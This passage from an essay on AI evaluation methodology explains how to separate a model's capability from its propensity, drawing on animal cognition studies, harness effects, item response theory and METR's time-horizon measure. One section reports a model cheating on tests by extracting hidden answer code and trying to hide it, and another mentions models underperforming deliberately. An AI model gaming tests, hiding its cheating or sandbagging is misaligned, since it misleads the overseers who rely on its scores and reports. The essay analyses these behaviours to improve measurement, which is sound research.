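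Passing these tests would not settle whether counting is separate from the capability. People also have to keep track of how many letters to move along, although they can look back at the rearranged alphabet. Counting is an extra demand if "reasoning by analogy" means seeing that two changes are alike, but it is part of the capability if the term means solving unfamiliar puzzles from start to finish. As with the child who could repeat words but not memorise a list, the answer depends on which capability the researcher has in mind.

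Researchers can also test whether extra demands hide a capability by adding one. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) has seven models do arithmetic while they interpret sentences. It excludes any type of sentence that a model interprets correctly less than 80% of the time without the arithmetic, so if the model does worse with the arithmetic, the sentence alone can't have been too hard for it. Models must also get at least 80% of the easiest sums right during the double task, so that they can't keep interpreting sentences well by ignoring the arithmetic.

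### Nim and his teachers

In the late 1970s, several psychologists claimed that apes could combine signs into sentences. Terrace, Petitto and colleagues had hoped to show the same for Nim, a chimpanzee who grew up among people who signed with him (*Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, 1979). Over about a year and a half, his teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of signs. Some followed a clear order. Nim put a verb before a sign for himself, as in "tickle me", 788 times, and after it only 158 times. A habit of putting certain signs first didn't explain this pattern.

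The researchers changed their explanation after studying three and a half hours of videotape. They found that 87% of Nim's utterances followed a teacher's without a clear pause, compared with about 69% for children at a similar stage. About 39% of these replies repeated some or all of the teacher's signs and added nothing. These copies therefore made up about a third of his utterances on the tapes, compared with 18% for the children. Only 7% of his utterances added something to what the teacher had signed, compared with 21% of the children's. He also often signed at the same time as his teachers, usually because he interrupted them.

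Neither the teachers nor the fluent signers who watched the lessons had noticed how much Nim depended on what the teacher had just signed. Terrace and colleagues found similar prompting in films of other apes. In one, a chimpanzee called Washoe seemed to describe a doll in a cup by signing "baby in my drink". Her teacher had pointed to the doll and then the cup, following the order of the English phrase. In another experiment, Washoe's trainers counted "blue" as a correct answer to a question about the colour of a red ball, because blue is a colour. Her answer might show that she knew what kind of answer the question needed, but not that she could name colours.

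The tapes are better evidence against Nim's grammar than against his vocabulary. Roughly half of his replies contained none of the signs that the teacher had just made, so he wasn't always copying. Terrace's team credited Nim with a sign only after three observers had each seen him use it without help on different occasions and he had used it spontaneously on five days in a row. He met this standard for 125 signs. But a combination isn't good evidence that an ape can form sentences if a teacher supplied its signs or their order.

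Prompting could also have hidden a capability, since an ape whose teachers are always asking for signs has little chance to start a conversation. This makes Nim's lack of spontaneous signing less informative, but it doesn't explain why his combinations grew no more complex. Over 19 months his vocabulary rose from 42 to 125 signs, while his average utterance stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs long. Children's utterances get longer and carry more information as they learn, but Nim's longer utterances mostly repeated signs.

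Gardner and Patterson, who also taught apes to sign, criticised Terrace's methods. Terrace replied in 1985 that they hadn't published enough about their own procedures for anyone to assess the criticism. Complete recordings would have helped both sides, because a list of an ape's signs doesn't show what its teacher signed first.

### The model or the model with its tools

The software around a language model can affect its score as Nim's teachers affected his, though the software's help may be more legitimate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that acts in the world as having two parts, the model itself and a harness. The harness is the code that writes prompts for the model, calls tools, keeps track of what has happened and passes the results back.

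Suppose a researcher gives a model a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The model solves 60% of them with a basic harness and nearly all of them with a second harness, which includes software from the model's developer for managing context, the text available to the model as it works. The model is the same in both tests, so the difference doesn't show that the model improved.

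A model needs software to pass its moves to an interactive puzzle and show it the results. The basic harness does this too, so 60% isn't the score of the model alone. The model may have lacked something it needed on the basic harness, or the second harness may have done part of the work for it.

Managing a model's context seems more like giving it a pencil than showing it the answers. A long puzzle produces a long record of moves, and a model that loses track of what it has tried may fail even if it can work out the rules. Notes would help it keep track without revealing anything about the puzzle. But taking good notes requires judging what matters, so if separate code selected which discoveries to keep, that code would be doing some of the reasoning the puzzle was supposed to test.

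Giving a model tools doesn't always raise its score. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested OpenAI's model o3 on puzzles that require working out a pattern from example grids. With a medium amount of reasoning, o3 got 77.6% right without tools and 75.9% with them. Reducing the amount of reasoning had a larger effect, lowering the score without tools to 68.6%.

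Harding and Sharadin would compare models by testing each under the conditions that suit it best, rather than in a common harness. On their account, the higher score this produces is good evidence of what the model can do in general, as long as the harness doesn't do the task for it. Firestone's argument doesn't settle whether to use a common harness, because giving two solvers the same equipment doesn't always give them equal conditions.

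For a company that plans to use the model with its developer's software, the higher score is the relevant one, because it was measured on the system the company will use. Someone who plans to run the model with only a basic harness should expect a result closer to the lower score. Neither needs to decide, for these purposes, whether the capability belongs to the model or to the model with its harness.

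To explain the result, a researcher does need to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Running other models on the second harness would help. If a much weaker model also came close to 100%, the harness would probably account for most of the score. If the weaker model gained nothing, the stronger one would have to be contributing something that the harness couldn't supply. The researcher could also use the basic harness and tell the original model to keep notes. If its score then rose to nearly 100%, the model would resemble the children who could rehearse a list but didn't think to do so. It would already have had the ability to keep notes, and the second harness would have supplied mainly the propensity.

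## Separating capability from propensity when only behaviour is observed

An examiner who has removed every unfair task demand and chosen a sensible harness still ends up with a score, and the score depends on how often the system tried as well as on how good it is. If a task that the system doesn't attempt always counts as a failure, then

success rate = chance of attempting × chance of success when attempting.

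When Mandelkern used this sum for Ginger's basketball shots, he supplied both numbers on the right. An examiner usually has only the number on the left, and many pairs fit it. A success rate of 0.30 fits all of these:

| Chance of attempting | Chance of success when attempting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

A system that fits the top row always tries but usually fails, while one that fits the bottom row seldom tries but nearly always succeeds when it does. If they were students, a teacher would want to give the first one lessons and motivate the second.

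The success rate does reveal something about both factors. Neither can be more than 1, so neither can be less than 0.30.

Sometimes an examiner can see which tasks a system attempted. If a student leaves 50 of 100 questions blank, gets 30 right and gets 20 wrong, she attempted half the questions and got 60% of those right. But the 60% figure overstates her ability on the whole exam if she left the hardest questions blank, which is why Harding and Sharadin warned against judging a model on a narrow range of attempts.

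The formula also needs a correction for multiple-choice tests, because a system can get answers right by guessing. With four options, a system that picks letters without reading the questions gets about 25%. A score of 30%, only slightly better than guessing, could therefore come from a system that reads one question in ten, gets 75% of those right, and guesses on the rest, since 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30.

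### What a change of incentives adds

Suppose an examiner offers a reward and the success rate rises from 0.30 to 0.60. If the reward changes only how often the system tries, its chance of success when it tries must be at least 0.60, and it must have attempted at most half the tasks before the reward. This rules out the top row of the table. The other two rows remain possible, because the system may have gone from attempting half the tasks to attempting all of them, or from a third to two-thirds. If a bigger reward raised the rate to 0.90, only the bottom row would remain possible.

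If no further reward raises the rate above 0.60, the system may now be trying every time, or it may be indifferent to all the rewards offered. Tolman's rats were hungry, so food revealed what they knew about the maze. It would have revealed much less if they had just eaten.

A reward can also change how well a system does when it tries. Offering a nervous pianist £10,000 for a perfect performance may make her play worse. With language models, examiners usually change the prompt instead of offering a reward, and a prompt that tells a model to check every step may improve its method as well as its effort. The calculation works only if the examiner has good reason to think the change affected just one of the two factors. Incentives can even produce misleading results, since a system that underperforms deliberately may do worse the more a good result seems to matter.

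### Lower and upper bounds

If a system succeeds reliably, and the examiner has ruled out luck, leaked answers and outside help, it has at least that much capability, whatever its inclinations. Failure doesn't set an upper limit in the same way. To get one, the examiner has to assume that the system attempted at least some minimum share of the tasks, *m*. Then

success rate ≤ chance of success when attempting ≤ success rate / *m*.

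If a system succeeded on 30% of the tasks and an examiner is sure that it attempted at least 80% of them, she can conclude that it succeeded in at most 37.5% of its attempts. If she is sure only that it attempted at least half, the limit rises to 60%. If it may have attempted as few as 30%, the limit is 100%, so the score provides no useful upper bound.

The same holds when a system never succeeds. A system with a success rate of 0.14 would still fail 20 tasks in a row about 5% of the time, so 20 failures don't firmly rule out a rate that high. If it attempted only half the tasks, an overall rate of 0.14 would mean it succeeds in 28% of its attempts. If it may not have tried at all, even 2,000 failures set no upper limit on how often it would succeed if it tried, much as Descartes conceded to More that nobody could prove that animals don't think.

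The distinction between capability and propensity matters to anyone who has to show that a system is harmless. Successes set a lower bound on capability, which is enough for a company that advertises its model's skill at chemistry. To claim that the model can't help make a poison, the company needs an upper bound, and therefore evidence that the model was trying when it failed. Good results on easier questions in the same format are reasonable evidence of effort, but a model that gives up when questions get hard would produce the same results.

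### Estimating both as latent variables

Psychologists have long estimated quantities that they can't observe from patterns of right and wrong answers. In item response theory, the standard method, capability is a latent variable, and a common formula for its effect is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the system's capability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *k* controls how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. With *k* = 1, a system succeeds half the time when its capability equals the difficulty, 88% of the time when its capability is two units higher, and 12% of the time when it is two units lower. More capability never lowers the probability of success. A researcher estimates *θ* by finding the value that makes the observed successes and failures most probable.

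Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a different curve for propensities, since these can be too strong as well as too weak. They ask how a system that likes red would choose between a red pot containing $100 and a blue pot containing $101, when the aim is to get the most money. Even a slight preference for red would make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot contains $200, the system could like red a good deal more and still choose correctly. Each question therefore tolerates a range of propensities, from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*, and the width of the range depends on what is at stake. Their formula multiplies two curves:

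probability of success = *C* × 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*θ* − *l*))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*u* − *θ*))).

Now *θ* is the propensity. The first fraction falls towards zero when the propensity is too weak for the question, and the second when it is too strong. The researchers set *C* so that a system in the middle of the range always succeeds, and make *k* larger for narrow ranges so that a system at either limit succeeds about half the time.

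On their scale of risk aversion, the acceptable range for the earlier choice between a certain $10 and two gambles is −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, a system at −1 always makes the best choice, a system at 1 makes it a little over half the time, and a system at 3 only about 4% of the time. If the upper limit were infinite, no amount of caution would make the best choice less likely, and the formula would become the one for capability.

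### What the measurements found

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models, including two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. They measured preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the tendency to give opinions on matters one knows nothing about. For each propensity, they used about 350 three-option questions, which they made easy so that a model would fail because of its inclinations rather than a lack of ability. They ran each model with prompts telling it to have the propensity at one of seven strengths, from one extreme to the other, and without such a prompt for comparison.

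The measured propensities mostly followed the instructions. The correlation between the two was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, though only four of the twelve models reached that level for introversion. This shows that the scale can detect an inclination induced by a prompt, but it is weaker evidence that a model has a stable inclination of its own. Without a prompt, Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, scored −2.79 for risk aversion, which is very reckless. When a prompt told it to have no preference about risk, it scored 1.33, which is fairly cautious. The curve fitted the answers to that prompt badly, so the 1.33 may mean little.

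The researchers then tested whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will get right. They trained a program to predict this from ratings of the 18 capabilities each question might demand, then added ratings of the range of propensities it tolerates. The main test had 360 questions about short passages. Half couldn't be answered from the passage, so a model that was too ready to answer would often go wrong. The predictions were scored by the chance that the program ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For models with a neutral prompt, adding the ratings for ultracrepidarianism raised the average score from 0.673 to 0.689.

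On six existing tests not designed around propensities, when the program had trained on other questions from the same tests, the propensity ratings added 0.0015, which could easily be chance. They added 0.019 when it had to predict results on a test that was not in its training data, and predictions improved for ten of the twelve models. These gains are small, and some of the improvement may come from ordinary difficulty that the 18 capability ratings missed. But they suggest that measuring only capability leaves out something that helps predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar tasks.

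In October 2026, Romero and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities, from impatience and the need for power to altruism and respect for tradition, with 8,376 questions. One language model wrote the questions, each with an intended range of propensities, and another rated the range without seeing the intended one. The two agreed exactly on 30.5% of the questions, and to within one level at both ends on 83.2%. Exact agreement was 62.1% for cooperativeness but only 6.2% for psychopathy. There is no independent way to tell which model was right. Romero and colleagues didn't use the questions to measure any system, so we don't yet know what the questions can predict.

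One reason Romero and colleagues give for measuring propensities is that the European Union's Code of Practice lists them separately from capabilities. To follow this division, an evaluator needs a way to tell which of the two a test has measured. But a model that succeeds three times in ten might fit any row of the table above.

### Whether the statistics presuppose the distinction

The latent-variable method can separate capability from propensity only because the researchers had already separated them when they wrote the questions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues needed some idea of what the models could do, apart from what they were inclined to do, to make questions so easy that capability didn't matter. The same assumption is explicit in the new battery, which defines cooperativeness as what a decision-maker would choose if it had no other biases "or capability limitations negatively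 affecting the decision".

When a model may not be trying to follow a prompt, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it lacks a capability or the propensity to use it. Llama 3.2 stayed on the cautious side of the scale for ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions beyond one's knowledge, even when a prompt told it to be extremely opinionated. The researchers suggest that it either lacked the capability to follow the prompt or resisted it, and the measurements can't show which.

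The shape of the curve also can't decide what counts as a capability. A student may be more or less willing to answer questions when she is unsure. If wrong answers lose no marks, more willingness never lowers her mark, so her willingness would follow the one-sided curve for capability. If the examiner deducts marks for wrong answers, she can be too willing, and the same trait needs the two-sided curve for propensity. But a change in the marking scheme shouldn't turn a capability into a propensity. Romero and colleagues don't treat such cases as a problem. They invite others to add traits such as creativity and curiosity to the battery, and say that some may turn out to be capabilities instead.

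Premack could therefore accept all these results and still say that an animal without the inclination lacks part of the competence. He would be agreeing that a competence has two parts, which researchers can measure separately and which both help to predict behaviour. The measurements still help to show whether the distinction is useful. If every prompt that made a model more willing to take risks also made it worse at arithmetic, it would be pointless to keep two scales. But a prompt that changes a model's choices between two pots of money presumably leaves it just as able to tell which pot contains more.

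### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses a measure that shows how much apparent capability can depend on how attempts are treated. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to the model. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* explains that METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rates and finds where the curve crosses 50%. This is the capability curve again, with human time as the measure of difficulty. It has no second variable for propensity, so anything else that affects a model's success changes its apparent capability.

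In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, a new model from OpenAI, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. By cheating, METR meant that a model exploited a bug in the test or used a method that the task didn't allow. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended on how METR scored such runs:

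| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a whole day, so the two larger figures lie far outside the test's range. Excluding the runs with cheating also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

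Suppose a model makes 100 runs on tasks of one length. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails honestly in 20, and passes by cheating in 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if those runs are excluded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The curve falls below 50% by this length only if cheating counts as failure, so that scoring rule gives a much shorter estimated horizon.

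These figures also bound the success rate the model would have had if it had made an honest attempt every time. The rate would be 40% if it would have failed every task on which it cheated, and 80% if it would have solved them all. The figure of 67% is right only if the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. A model that cheats mainly when it is stuck would have done worse, so leaving out those runs would overstate its success rate.

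Even the lowest figure is a safe lower bound only if METR detected all the cheating, because any undetected cheating counts as an honest success. *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, published in The Decoder, reports that the model tried to hide its cheating.

### What each way of scoring assumes

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This fits the view that a capability includes a propensity to use it, since a model that looked up the answer gets no credit even if it could have written the program honestly. Counting cheating as failure also suits a user who wants to know what the model will produce within the rules when simply given a task. It can also suit someone who separates capability from propensity and only wants a cautious estimate of capability. METR seems to belong in this last group, because it called cheating an undesirable propensity and said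 that its testing focused on capabilities.

Leaving out the runs with cheating applies the conditional analysis. Harding and Sharadin would discard these runs, as they would a refusal, because a model that steals the answer isn't trying to work it out. This treatment comes closest to measuring how likely the model is to succeed when it tries. But it also produced the widest interval, because the model's attempts without cheating covered too few of the long tasks.

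Counting cheating as success leaves the model's inclination to follow the rules out of its measured capability, but it also changes the task to getting a submission past METR's checks by any means. Measuring this is useful to someone who worries that a model might break into computer systems, but less useful to a company that wants new software, because there will be no hidden answer for the model to find.

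METR relied on other evidence for its overall view. Based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, it believed that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, which suggests a way to narrow the range. Testers could explicitly forbid each known loophole and run the same tasks again. If the model stopped cheating and solved most of the tasks it used to cheat on, the 11.3-hour figure was too low. If it stopped cheating but failed them, the figure was about right, provided the new wording hadn't also made the model give up sooner.

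Longer tasks would solve a different problem. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can't do to set an upper limit on its time horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, so the upper limit was imprecise even without a dispute about cheating.

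In November 2026, METR published a further update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A person reading the work may notice a trick that an automatic check would reward, so tasks judged by people could make cheating easier to catch. But a useless design doesn't show the best the model could produce unless the staff can assume it was trying its best.

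### Evidence from inside the system

Looking inside a system could help when its behaviour is ambiguous. A language model computes long lists of numbers between receiving a question and producing an answer. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as the correct answer. If the probe finds the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one or refuses to reply, the model's failure wasn't due to a lack of information. Hu and Levy found similar evidence in their models' probabilities, which often favoured the grammatical sentence when the models' replies did not.

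However, the information may come partly from the probe. Suppose a model can't add 23 and 34, but its internal numbers encode both. A powerful enough probe could learn to add them and output 57. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the probe simple and by trying the same probe on an untrained network. If the probe gets the sums right there too, it is probably doing the adding itself.

The model may not use an answer even if it has worked it out. A forester can read a tree's age from its rings, but the rings don't control how the tree grows. Some of the information in a model's internal numbers may likewise be a by-product that has no effect on what it writes.

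Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of internal information by changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If they change the model's internal record from 23 to 24 and its answer goes from 57 to 58, the model was using the record. If the answer stays the same, it probably wasn't, though there may be a second copy elsewhere in the network. Such changes can also do general damage, so researchers should check that a random change of the same size doesn't have the same effect.

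They also need to run the check on the task that interests them. Premack's rats used the width of a gap when they jumped, but that doesn't show they could use it for anything else. If a model uses a stored fact to complete sentences, but no prompt ever gets it to use the fact in an argument, the fact is like the grammar of Chomsky's patient. A full account of the system should mention the stored fact, but the model can't yet argue from it.

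A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal numbers, and OpenAI gave METR access to the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model writes that it can't solve a problem and will look for the hidden tests instead, that is good evidence of what it was attempting. But the reasoning is also model output, and training can change it. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on the content of its reasoning, because such training could push a model to hide its intentions.

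Internal evidence might eventually let researchers measure the second factor in the formula directly. Suppose they found a pattern in a model's internal numbers that appears whenever it starts to look for a loophole, and could suppress it. Every run would then be free of at least that kind of cheating, and the success rate would show what the model can do when it tries. Whether the altered model still counts as the one METR tested depends largely on how much information the change supplies. If the researchers only turn down one pattern, this is like giving Chomsky's patient a drug that contains no English. If they have to adjust thousands of numbers differently for each task, they may be solving the tasks themselves.
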